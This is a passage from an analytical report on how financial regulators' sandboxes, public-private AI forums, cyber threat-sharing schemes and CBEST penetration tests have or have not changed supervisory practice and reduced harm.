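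Brazil's central bank began its first sandbox cycle in December 2021, in a market that a few banks dominate. It received 52 proposals and authorised seven. Three of the seven came from very large groups: the card business of Itaú, one of the country's four biggest financial institutions; Mercado Pago, the payments arm of Latin America's largest online marketplace; and the American bank JP Morgan. This looks like the privilege that Knight and Mitchell describe. But large firms may simply have submitted more mature projects, and the evidence of favouritism would be stronger if they had made up only a small share of the applicants.

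Relief from ordinary rules was valuable. For example, two platforms for trading bank loans could record ownership on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, while their competitors had to register each trade with an authorised registry. The committee in charge openly discussed the danger of unfair advantage and rejected some projects because they would have needed a change in the law. As a direct precaution against riskwashing, it also required participants to tell customers that the product was experimental and that the central bank had not endorsed it.

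The central bank kept less strictly to the time limit. It had planned to end the first cycle in December 2022 but let some projects continue until December 2024. Extra time can produce better evidence about a product, but this extension meant that a few firms had up to three years under rules that their competitors could not use.

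## What came of the standing forums on AI in finance?

A consultative forum produces minutes and advice, rather than a report on how one product performed as a sandbox does, so judging what it achieved means checking whether anyone acted on the advice. UK finance has an unusually long record to check, starting with the Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum, which the Bank of England and the FCA opened in October 2020. The authorities have since published one set of expectations on banks' models, including AI models, that supervisors can examine banks against, but they would probably have written it without the forum.

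### The forum's members and their advice

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum* page gives the forum three aims: to share information about the practical difficulties of using AI, to gather views on where principles, guidance or examples of good practice might help, and to consider whether industry should keep giving advice afterwards. More than 100 people applied to join. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Public-Private Forum final report* (2022) lists the 21 members the two authorities chose. Eleven worked for banks, insurers, card networks and other financial or credit-data companies. Eight came from technology companies, including two from Amazon Web Services and one each from Microsoft and IBM. The other two came from research institutions. The Treasury and the data protection regulator were among the observers. No consumer organisation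 had a seat, so the forum lacked the third party that Ayres and Braithwaite recommend.

Over a year, members took part in four online meetings and several workshops, speaking for themselves rather than for their employers. They discussed data, then model risk, then governance, because a fault in one can carry into the next. For example, a lender's records may include few people from some group, a model trained on those records may misjudge that group's applications, and the lender may not have made anyone responsible for catching the error.

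Members argued that many of AI's risks come from the data that goes into a model rather than from the algorithm. Firms were buying satellite images and other unusual data from outside companies and could not always check its quality or origin. Members also discussed model risk, the danger of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Their main worry there was complexity, especially in models that keep learning from live data and so change after the firm has approved them. They considered banks' existing risk structures a good starting point for governing AI and suggested that a central body in each firm should set its AI standards.

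Members were most informative about their own industry's weaknesses. Some firms set a high threshold for what counted as a material change to a model, because such a change can send the model back through the whole approval process, which is slow. They could do this because no guidance defined "material". Risk teams did not hold the retraining of AI models to the resilience standards they applied to other systems, and this had already caused problems at some firms. Some banks had also switched to AI for credit decisions but kept older models for calculating their capital, although under international rules both should use the same logic.

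These are more likely to be hidden risks than most of what sandboxes found, because firms have little reason to volunteer them. But members did not name any firms or say how many there were, and outsiders cannot see what the Bank already had on file.

The members asked the authorities to explain how existing rules apply to AI, with case studies and a list of high-risk uses. They suggested model-risk rules like SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, which some UK banks were already using as a template. They also wanted an industry body for practitioners and more public-private meetings that would include civil society, but they warned against regulation that was "too strict and too early".

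The forums did not settle who should set the standards for auditing AI, or whether an auditor should examine the model, the data or both. They also left open how much explanation each use requires and when many small changes add up to a new model. Members described how one model's output can become another's input, so that errors spread between firms in ways that are hard to predict, but they did not agree on how closely anyone should monitor the system as a whole.

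### How much of what followed did the forum cause?

The forum's clearest effect was a discussion paper. In the foreword to the final report, the two authorities promised to publish one within the year, and the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022) followed in October, expressly "in response to" the forum. It kept the forum's division into data, models and governance, and partly met the forum's main request by setting out which existing rules apply to AI. The authorities might have consulted the industry anyway, since the UK government and several foreign regulators were publishing plans for AI at the time, but it is reasonable to credit the forum with this paper.

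The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023) came next. It summarised the 54 responses to that paper, so it resulted only indirectly from the forum. Industry bodies made up almost a quarter of the respondents and banks another fifth. Most respondents opposed a regulatory definition of AI for finance and considered firms' existing governance structures sufficient. The authorities added no policy proposals of their own. Twenty months after the forum's report, they had gathered a wider range of views but imposed no new requirement specific to AI.

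The banks' model-risk rules seem to owe less to the forum than the timing suggests. Its members asked for something like SR 11-7 in February 2022, and in June the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, proposed such rules. But the PRA's *CP6/22* (2022) attributes the proposal to shortcomings that the PRA had found itself. Its staff had seen poor practice when banks applied for permission to use their own models to calculate capital. A review attached to the 2018 stress test had found that some areas needed substantial improvement, including boards' understanding of the models. The PRA had also published principles for stress-test models in 2018, two years before the forum first met.

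The proposal cites the forum only in a footnote, as the source for a list of what makes AI models risky, such as their speed, opacity and use of larger datasets. On this evidence, the forum informed the rules but did not prompt them. It may have contributed a little more than the footnote shows. In its final policy, published in *PS6/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects firms to manage the risk that a series of small recalibrations adds up to a material change that nobody has tested. This is close to the question about small changes that the forum had left open, although the PRA does not say where the idea came from.

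Under the policy's five principles, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and rank them by risk, have its board oversee them and make a named senior manager accountable, test them during development, have independent staff validate them, and have procedures for when a model underperforms. The PRA's definition of a model is broad enough to include AI that produces recommendations rather than numbers. The principles are supervisory expectations rather than statutory rules, but a supervisor can ask a bank for its inventory and check whether it is complete. The PRA planned to assess a sample of banks in the first year.

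The expectations took effect on 17 May 2024. The PRA had proposed to apply them to all UK banks and building societies, with lighter treatment for small ones, but the final version covers only those with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. The PRA said it had not yet settled its definition of a small firm and would address the other firms later. Forum members had observed that smaller, newer firms sometimes use more complex AI than large ones, so the narrower scope may leave out some of the models that most need checking.

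The forum's other descendant is the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the FCA announced in September 2024 (Payment Expert, *Bank of England emphasises collaboration with AI Consortium*, 2024). Members of the forum had asked for the dialogue to continue, respondents in 2023 had recommended the forum as a template, and the Bank of England (2026) calls the Consortium the forum's successor. The forum therefore probably did lead to the Consortium, at least in its form. But the Consortium first met on 2 May 2025, more than three and a half years after the forum's last meeting, and large language models came into general use during that gap.

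### Did the Consortium tell supervisors anything new?

According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium* page, the new body is meant to discuss AI risks and also to inform the two authorities' approach to them. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) list 26 members for the first meeting, including those who sent apologies. Two of them, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Kate Rosenshine of Microsoft, had also sat on the forum. The list again included no consumer organisations. It also didn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which develop many of the models that members went on to discuss, although Microsoft and Amazon Web Services had seats.

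At the Consortium's first meeting, members raised their growing reliance on outside suppliers. Members of the earlier forum had already reported in 2022 that firms were using far more third-party models and struggled to check them properly. Respondents in 2023 complained that suppliers did not always provide enough information, warned that shared exposure could increase systemic risk, and pointed to a paper on critical suppliers that the authorities had already published. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, also told the Consortium meeting that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had just set out its view of AI and financial stability.

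The Consortium did add detail about how the risk works. It set up workshops on supplier concentration, AI-driven contagion between firms, explaining generative AI, and novel "edge" uses where ordinary controls may not fit. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October 2025, members said that if many firms used the same AI models to help write software, their programs would become very similar, so a single flaw could affect firms that seemed to have nothing in common.

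The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February report that suppliers change their models, often at short notice, and that the firms using them have limited control over when. A bank could therefore validate a model in January and be running a different one in March. Some members also questioned the kill switch as a safeguard, because shutting down an AI system in an emergency might block payments across the financial system.

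By June, members of the concentration workshop had surveyed people in their professional network, and the results suggested that firms have few alternatives for models and computing power. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June do not give the number of respondents, and a survey of members' own contacts is better as illustration than as measurement. Another workshop made a suggestion that supervisors can act on more easily. They should ask whether the whole system can observe and contain AI failures, as well as whether each firm is using AI safely, because a shared error may stay invisible until someone compares several firms, which a supervisor can do but a single bank cannot.

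Supervisors could also learn about AI without either body. At a UK Parliament hearing in October 2025, the Bank's Tom Mutton cited a joint survey with the FCA in which only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of their models. He and his colleagues also discussed herding, where many trading systems react in the same way and exaggerate a market movement. The forum's members had warned of herding in 2022, when they already called it a well-documented risk. Supervisors could learn from the survey how common a weakness was across the industry, and from the members how it arose.

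The authorities have so far responded to supplier dependence mostly with more joint work. The Consortium's workshop has been working with a taskforce of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, another public-private body, to make AI supply chains more transparent. Under the model-risk expectations, a bank needs enough documentation to validate its use of a bought-in model, but the PRA accepts that suppliers are not obliged to disclose proprietary information. A supervisor can therefore criticise a bank for missing documentation that only the supplier can provide. In June, members suggested standard reporting of AI incidents and voluntary reporting of AI outputs. The co-chairs promised a final publication later in the year and a second phase of the Consortium.

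The June meeting also produced indirect evidence of changed practice. Members complained that firms often have to classify generative AI systems as high risk under the PRA's model-risk framework, which makes it hard to apply lighter controls to minor uses. The complaint suggests that firms are following the framework, since they would otherwise have little reason to object to it. Members proposed considering mitigating factors, and Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the PRA planned to refine the framework in 2026. If the PRA adopts the members' proposal, the Consortium will have changed an expectation that supervisors enforce, in the direction that firms prefer. Judging whether the change was sensible or a case of informational capture would require evidence of how often these systems fail, from a source other than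 the firms.

### Why some talk becomes an expectation

Singapore took a similar route. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which is both central bank and supervisor, issued voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT. Its Veritas Initiative then brought financial and technology firms together to develop ways to check AI systems against those principles. By 2022 the Bank of England was citing FEAT and Veritas as examples of foreign approaches to AI regulation. A later consortium, Project MindForge, examined the risks of generative AI, and in November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines on managing AI risk. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but MAS can consider compliance when it assesses a firm.

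The consortia gave MAS years of practical work to draw on before it wrote anything its supervisors could examine. That order of events does not prove that the guidelines depended on the work. Nor does the four-month gap between the forum's report and the PRA's proposal prove that the forum caused the proposal. The two proposals differed more clearly in content, since MAS proposed guidelines specifically for AI, while the PRA relied on principles for all models.

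The U.S. Department of the Treasury has been running roundtables called the AI Innovation Series. Its *READOUT* (2026) covers the third, held on 27 April, where banks, insurers, asset managers, technology firms and regulators discussed cybersecurity and risk management. Several firms complained that suppliers may adopt AI tools without telling them. Members of the UK Consortium had made a similar complaint in February. Participants also asked for consistent rules on reporting incidents, suggested that regulators should not punish firms for what they report, and wanted more feedback on the suspicious-activity reports they file. The UK forum's members had made a related point in 2022, that firms cannot properly train an AI model to detect money laundering if they never learn which of their reports were genuine.

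The Treasury plans to use these conversations in recommendations to "address barriers to innovation", and a working group will look at opportunities and risks for financial stability. The Federal Reserve had revised its model-risk guidance before the April roundtable, so the roundtable cannot have prompted the revision. As in the UK, supervisors went through a separate process to change the text they use to examine banks.

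These few cases suggest that a forum's advice becomes an expectation when a supervisor already has its own evidence of a problem, an existing text to build on, and authority over the firms that would have to change. The PRA had all three for model risk. There were no agreed standards for AI auditing, so the forum could only list questions about it. Supplier concentration is hard to address because a forum of banks and their supervisors can describe what model developers do but cannot make them change it.

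A forum's purpose also affects what it produces. The UK forum set out to support safe adoption, and its report carried a disclaimer that nothing in it indicated future policy. The disclaimer let members speak freely and protected the authorities' independence, but it also meant that nobody had to accept or reject the advice. In late 2025 the Bank held three further roundtables, this time on the constraints firms face in adopting AI. Meetings like these are likely to produce requests for clarity and flexibility, because participants need both. Evidence that a product harms customers is more likely to come from complaints, inspections or consumer groups.

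### Parliament's charge of "wait and see"

The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities for moving too slowly in its *15th Report*, published on 20 January 2026. According to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*, the Committee found that the authorities were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms could prepare for shocks that automated systems might set off. It also asked the FCA for detailed guidance, by the end of 2026, on what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and on how well senior managers should understand the systems they are responsible for.

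The Treasury Committee's *7th Special Report* (2026) published the authorities' replies on 16 April. The Bank rejected the charge, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Breeden wrote that the Bank was running scenario analysis and simulations and studying with foreign counterparts how AI agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) adds that the tests would focus on herding. According to Linklaters, the FCA considers its existing rulebook flexible enough. For example, its Consumer Duty already requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether or not the firms use AI.

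The Bank has the better answer. It could cite expectations that had applied to the largest users of models since 2024, and by April AI adoption had become one of its core supervisory priorities. Its simulations can model herding without requiring any firm to show that it would cope, so they are not quite what the Committee asked for. The letter also came three months after the report, so it does not show how much of the testing would have happened without pressure from Parliament.

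The FCA's argument is weaker because flexible rules help a firm only if it can tell what they require. In February 2022 the forum's members asked for clarification with case studies. By 2023 the discussion paper had listed the relevant rules, but some respondents again asked for guidance with worked examples of how to apply them. The request had no deadline until a parliamentary committee added one, almost four years after the forum's report.

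## Has voluntary sharing of cyber threat information reduced harm?

Members of the UK's AI forums met a few times a year and mostly described problems in general terms. In cybersecurity, firms and governments exchange specific technical data, some of it automatically and around the clock, which should make results easier to measure. US inspectors have audited one such scheme since its early years. They have counted participants and data but have not established whether anyone suffered fewer attacks. Independent researchers have found that sharing can speed up the analysis of threats, but hardly anyone has studied its effect on breaches.

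### What firms share and why they hold back

Most of the shared data consists of indicators, technical signs that an attack is imminent, under way or complete. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) gives a malicious website as an example. A bank that receives the site's address can block it before any employee follows a link there. Firms also exchange details of vulnerabilities and accounts of incidents.

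Machines can exchange indicators such as IP addresses in seconds, but an attacker can switch to a new address almost as fast. A description of the attacker's methods stays useful for longer, though it takes more work to write and reveals more about the victim.

Firms exchange much of this information through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which collect reports from firms in one industry and pass them to the other members. FS-ISAC serves financial firms and IT-ISAC serves technology companies.

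The Congressional Research Service says in *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* that sharing seems a cheap way for companies to improve their security, given what a breach can cost in investigation, repairs, fraud and lost sales. Sharing also carries legal risks, because a firm that describes a breach may give evidence to customers who want to sue it, or to its regulator. Competitors who pool information may worry about antitrust law, which forbids some kinds of cooperation between rivals. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that members of sector centres fear for their reputations, and that some take more information than they give while keeping all the benefits of membership.

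This last problem is free-riding. Suppose a firm spends $2,000 of staff and lawyers' time writing up an attack, and the report saves each of 100 other members $100. The other members gain $10,000, but the firm loses $2,000. If every member avoids that loss by not reporting, there will be no reports. Legal protection can reduce the $2,000 expense, but the problem persists because the firm still gets no share of the $10,000.

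### What the 2015 Act changed

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015 to deal with the legal obstacles. It allows private firms to share information about threats and defences with one another and with the federal government. Firms that follow its procedures are protected from lawsuits over the sharing and from antitrust liability. The shared information is also exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the Act also restricts how regulators may use it. Before sharing, firms must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

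In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government considered mandatory reporting necessary to get a more complete picture of attacks across the country. The law collects accounts of attacks that have already happened, whereas the 2015 Act supports a continuous exchange of information that might stop an attack.

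The 2015 Act was in force at the start of December 2026, but only under an extension due to end on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* dates the first renewal to 12 November, in the bill that ended a government shutdown. The Act lapsed again at the end of January 2026, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). President Trump signed a second renewal on 3 February, which applied retroactively from the original expiry date and ran until 30 September, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

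A longer renewal has wide support but has stalled in the Senate. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act by ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long extension to bar the government from pressuring social media companies over what users post.

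These lapses offer a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and the first lapse lasted only six weeks, during which firms may have expected Congress to renew the Act. Still, legal protection plausibly does more to persuade a cautious firm to join than to keep an experienced one sharing.

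### Why the number of indicators misleads

The Act's main federal channel is Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has offered since 2016 through the agency now called the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its own security equipment, which can then send and receive indicators automatically. Software flags possible personal information for an analyst to check. CISA distributes the indicators through three collections: one for federal agencies, one for outside organisations that sign an additional agreement, and a "public" one, open to all participants but not to the general public.

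The department's inspector general audits the scheme every two years. The latest audit, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (26 September 2025), gives these annual figures, which count some suggested defensive measures as indicators.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.73 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.41 |
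| 2019 | 268 | 4.58 |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.04 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.89 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.81 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.05 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.28 |

Between 2020 and 2022, the number of participants in AIS fell by more than half and the number of indicators fell by 93%. Two years later, the number of indicators had almost recovered. Measured by volume, AIS appeared to have collapsed and then revived.

Most of each change came from a single participant. A federal partner that had been sharing about 9 million indicators stopped in 2022, which accounts for nearly all of that year's fall. In March 2024 a cybersecurity platform joined and began sharing indicators from its customers. That year it supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, adding more than 4 million indicators to each. All the other participants together shared fewer than 2.3 million. If the platform sent the same indicators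 to both collections, the total of 10.28 million counts them twice.

Running AIS costs CISA about $1 million a month. If that cost stayed constant, each indicator cost about $15 in 2022 and a little over $1 in 2024. This 92% drop mostly reflects one company's decision to connect its platform, rather than an improvement in efficiency.

Volume is also a poor guide to usefulness. An earlier audit, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), covered 2019 and 2020. CISA told the inspectors that indicators had increased by 162% and credited its outreach to other agencies, but the inspectors could not validate the number. Although the period included the busiest year on record, federal and private users told the inspectors that most indicators lacked the context needed to act on them. The inspectors had reported the same problem for 2017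 and 2018, and had concluded that the information was not good enough to be effective in reducing threats.

A security team cannot tell from an internet address alone when an attacker last used it or for what. The address might belong to a rented server that now hosts a legitimate business, and blocking it could cut off customers. Poor indicators also take up analysts' time. Suppose a team can check 50 alerts a day. If a large feed produces 500 alerts a day, 20 of them genuine, the team will find about two of the genuine ones by checking at random. If a smaller feed produces 50 a day, ten of them genuine, the team will find all ten. CISA has since added a score giving its opinion of each indicator, so participants can filter out the weaker ones.

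The sector centre IT-ISAC objects that critics also misread the participant numbers. Thousands of companies belong to sector centres, so far more of them have access to AIS indicators than connect to the system directly. The fall from 304 participants to 105 therefore probably exaggerates how many firms lost access. Wider access does not answer the complaint about quality, though, because companies that receive indicators without context through a sector centre have the same problem as direct participants.

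For the 2025 audit, the inspectors asked 135 AIS participants for feedback and received replies from ten, all private organisations. The ten described AIS as useful and effective for protecting their systems, but organisations that had lost interest in the scheme were presumably less likely to reply.

### What the government measured instead of harm

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked beyond AIS in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) and counted 11 methods that 14 agencies used to share cyber threat information with operators of essential services. The White House had just published a plan with eight initiatives to improve this sharing. GAO found that the plan had no outcome-oriented measures, so nobody could tell later whether they had worked.

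The responsible White House office agreed with the finding but rejected the recommendation to set such measures. In December 2024 its officials described efforts to include them in a later version of the plan, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. GAO also asked CISA to assess whether agencies were using the right mix of sharing methods. CISA sent agendas, presentations and notes from its briefings. These show what CISA produced, but GAO replied that they did not provide the comparison it had requested.

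Representatives of an outside organisation complained to GAO that the FBI had briefed them on a threat about five months after it was identified. A tally of meetings would count that briefing as information shared, even though an attacker could have completed an attack long before. An outcome measure might capture whether the information arrived in time to prevent harm.

A second review, IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (December 2025), combines the findings of inspectors at six departments and the office that coordinates US intelligence. They concluded that sharing had improved during 2023 and 2024 and that agencies had used the information appropriately, meaning for the purpose of mitigating a threat. They did not test whether the threat receded, because the Act requires them to examine policies, secrecy classifications, volumes,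 privacy and barriers to sharing, but not whether attacks became less frequent or less damaging.

Several agencies had problems with the sharing, despite the reassuring overall verdict. One security team at the Treasury received information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active, although another Treasury office was satisfied with what it received. The Defense Intelligence Agency received information in May 2023 that was too inaccurate to act on. The Department of Energy reported that industry partners were growing tired of the number of indicators they received. The Department of Justice found that some companies still feared antitrust problems, and that some thought cooperating with law enforcement could bring regulatory trouble. Congress had legislated to remove such fears eight or nine years earlier.

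In one decision that looks like a judgement about results, CISA stopped sharing classified indicators after 2023 because they had proved "more costly in technology and manpower than any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had not measured the successes either, but it did drop a service it no longer thought worth the money, which few forums have done.

The report also addresses the main fear about the Act in 2015, that the government would use security as a pretext to collect personal data. Officials at all seven bodies knew of no harm to privacy or civil liberties. Senior prosecutors could not recall using information shared under the Act as evidence in a criminal case. The Department of Justice does not track such uses, and much of the other evidence relies on what officials told the inspectors, so the report provides moderate evidence that the safeguards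 worked.

### Do firms that share suffer fewer breaches?

No published study appears to compare breaches at members of FS-ISAC, or of any other sector centre, with breaches at similar firms outside it. Maasberg and Liu (2015), in *Network Effects and Data Breaches*, set out to examine the opposing effects on the number of breaches of sharing among defenders and of the black market where attackers trade tools and stolen data, but their paper describes research in progress. Yang, Kwon and Lee (2020), in *The impact of information sharing legislation on cybersecurity industry*, found that the 2015 Act's economic effect on cybersecurity firms varied with firm size, but they did not measure the number of attacks on those firms' customers.

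The best-designed study examined the sharing of patient records rather than cyber threat information. Temple University's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* describes this study, by Sunil Wattal and colleagues, of more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015. Some of the hospitals joined exchanges for sharing patient records with one another. The researchers compared changes in breaches at these hospitals with changes at others, matched similar hospitals, and used a further statistical method in case safer hospitals were more likely to join. Joining an exchange reduced the likelihood of a breach by 35%.

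This result is about sharing medical records, so it is not evidence that sharing threat data works. Hospitals that joined also adopted more security software, and the effect was larger in states with security laws for the exchanges. Joining may have reduced breaches because it gave hospitals a reason to improve their defences. To join AIS, a participant only has to sign an agreement and connect a server, which is a much weaker requirement.

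Other researchers have measured steps that come before any reduction in harm. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) analysed 39,639 threat events that 485 organisations had contributed to a sharing platform in Luxembourg, where participants add information to one another's reports until a threat is fully characterised. The researchers found large economies of scale in the time this took. Faster analysis prevents harm only if it finishes before the attack and someone acts on it, and the study measured neither.

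It also matters whether shared information is new. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community with more than 4,000 members that published a list of malicious web domains. The study found that the coalition mostly collected information from existing industry sources. Its list had few false positives but increasingly covered ordinary phishing and similar abuse, which other services already handled. Existing detection systems had already identified 58.4% of the domains when the coalition listed them.

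The community did better on COVID-19, the subject for which it had formed. Existing systems already included only 25.1% of the domains related to it. But *Helping hands* reports that these domains made up between 1.4% and 3.6% of the list. In a list of 10,000 domains, 140 to 360 would relate to the pandemic, and roughly 105 to 270 of those would be new. A community with a narrow subject and members who know it well may therefore add more than a larger one that collects everything. This is a reason to expect more from sector centres than from AIS, although nobody has compared them directly.

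*The Successes of Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a paper that Lawfare introduced, collects cases from several sectors in which organisations avoided harm because of something another organisation had shared. These cases show that sharing can prevent harm and can explain how. Because the researchers looked for successes, the collection cannot show how often sharing helps or how often warnings arrive too late.

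A proper comparison of members with non-members would face two problems beyond the self-selection that affects most forums. Members often pass indicators to security vendors, who use them to protect all their customers, including non-members, so the comparison would understate the effect of sharing. Attackers may also respond to better-defended members by targeting non-members instead. The comparison would then overstate the benefit, because some of the harm to members would have been shifted to non-members rather than prevented.

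In May 2024 the Treasury launched a feed that combines threat data from several sources for financial institutions. If it had connected institutions in random order, researchers could have compared early and late joiners over the following months. They could have counted the attacks that a bank blocked because of the feed and that its other tools had missed, and checked whether losses also fell.

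### Sixteen months without an advisory council

Sharing also depends on meetings where people discuss what the data means. For almost two decades, the main US setting for these meetings was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which DHS established in 2006. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)* describes pairs of councils, one made up of government bodies and one that the operators in a sector, such as energy or water, organised and governed themselves. Federal law generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public. CIPAC was exempt from this and some other requirements, so companies could discuss their weaknesses without informing attackers, customers or the press.

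Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, closed CIPAC in March 2025 as part of a wider removal of the department's advisory bodies. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* reports that operators felt blindsided and that many lost access to threat intelligence and support they relied on. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, adds that some sectors reduced their contact with the government. The oil and gas sector stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings until DHS could restore legal protection.

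That decision is good evidence of changed practice because it was a specific act, with a stated reason, that followed directly from the closure. It also helps separate the forum's effects from those of its legal status. The oil and gas companies kept their working group and could presumably still have sent its findings to officials by other means, but they withheld them because confidentiality had ended.

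It is much harder to say whether the closure led to more incidents. The 2015 Act lapsed twice during the same period. Daniel, of the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call that lower staffing and funding had led CISA to issue fewer alerts and another agency to begin adding context to only some newly reported vulnerabilities. Attackers were changing too. In a letter quoted by Starks, 35 business groups wrote that AI systems could now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed". Any of these could have caused an increase in attacks. Operators who stop talking to the government may also stop telling it about incidents, which would lower the official count.

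All sectors lost the council at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. But sectors probably relied on it to different degrees, and someone with access to confidential incident reports could check whether those that lost the most contact suffered more harm. For now, the evidence of damage comes mainly from operators and policy specialists who wanted the council back. They can credibly describe the loss of trust they experienced, but they could not observe which attacks the council would have prevented.

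DHS announced a replacement on 1 July 2026, nearly sixteen months after the closure. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience–Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) has councils for individual sectors, industry, regions and cross-sector threats. CyberScoop presents ANCHOR-CI's exemption from open-meeting law as a key difference from CIPAC, but FDD describes the new body as preserving protections that CIPAC already had.

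The larger change is that CISA's director has the final say over who becomes a member under ANCHOR-CI, whereas industries selected their own representatives under CIPAC. FDD thinks this could let the government bring people together faster when a threat emerges. It could also make it harder for an industry to fill the seats with its preferred advocates. But a director could pass over companies that criticise the agency, and an operator that doubts the selection process may say less. FDD therefore recommends that CISA publish its eligibility rules, let sectors nominate members and explain its choices.

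### Confidentiality and public accountability

The case for confidentiality is strong when the information could help an attacker. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) recommends limiting a sharing community to highly trusted participants to reduce the risks of sharing. A company that has found an unrepaired flaw in a pipeline's controls cannot safely describe it in a public meeting, and officials would learn less if companies had to do so. The conduct of the oil and gas companies after March 2025 suggests that this concern is real and not just an excuse for secrecy.

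But the same councils also advise the government. The official notice for ANCHOR-CI tasks its members with "forming recommendations" on security as well as reviewing threats. Disclosing a recommendation to delay a costly security requirement would not usually help an attacker, and open-meeting rules exist to expose that sort of advice. CIPAC published its charter and, from 2022, its meeting agendas. An outsider could learn from these that a meeting had taken place and what it was about, but not whether industry had persuaded officials to weaken a rule.

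DHS could keep discussions of threats closed and publish the councils' policy recommendations, including any dissent, after removing technical details. This would make some members more guarded when they give advice. That seems acceptable, because officials can find other opinions on a proposed rule more easily than other sources of information about a company's own weaknesses.

Inspectors with access to confidential records can provide accountability for the threat data itself, which publication cannot. They already examine how agencies handle the data, and Congress could use a renewal of the 2015 Act to give them better questions to answer. They could report how long indicators took to reach users, what share were new to those users, and how often one stopped an attack that other defences had missed. All three figures could be published without naming any company.

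## Do joint tests and exercises find weaknesses that discussion misses?

In a forum or an information-sharing scheme, a supervisor hears about a firm's weakness only if someone at the firm has noticed it and is willing to mention it. A threat-led test depends less on what staff notice or disclose, because outside specialists attack the firm's live systems and the supervisor receives their findings. The UK's testing scheme, CBEST, has repeatedly found basic faults at large financial firms. Its published results do not show whether the firms stayed safer afterwards.

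### A CBEST test from start to finish

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA have used CBEST since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* explains that the regulator can request a test as part of regular supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also ask for one. The firm then appoints a control group of a few senior people, who run the test and are the only staff who know about it. If the security team knew, the test would only show how well the team performs when it expects an attack.

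The regulator and the firm then agree what to test. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator names the services whose failure could threaten financial stability or seriously harm customers. The firm proposes the systems that support those services and explains its choice. Together they decide what the testers should try to achieve, such as interrupting a service or reaching confidential data.

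The firm hires accredited specialists for two jobs. The first, which takes about ten weeks, is to work out who might attack the firm and what those attackers could learn about it from outside. The specialists turn this into scenarios, and the regulator comments on them at a workshop.

The second job is the simulated attack, which takes about 14 weeks. The testers usually report their progress every week, and the control group can stop them if a service is in danger. If the regulator agrees, the group can also help testers who get stuck to reach the next stage, so that they have time to test the inner defences too. The testers' report must mention this help. Some attacks would be illegal or too destructive, so the testers may stop at the point where a real attacker could do damage.

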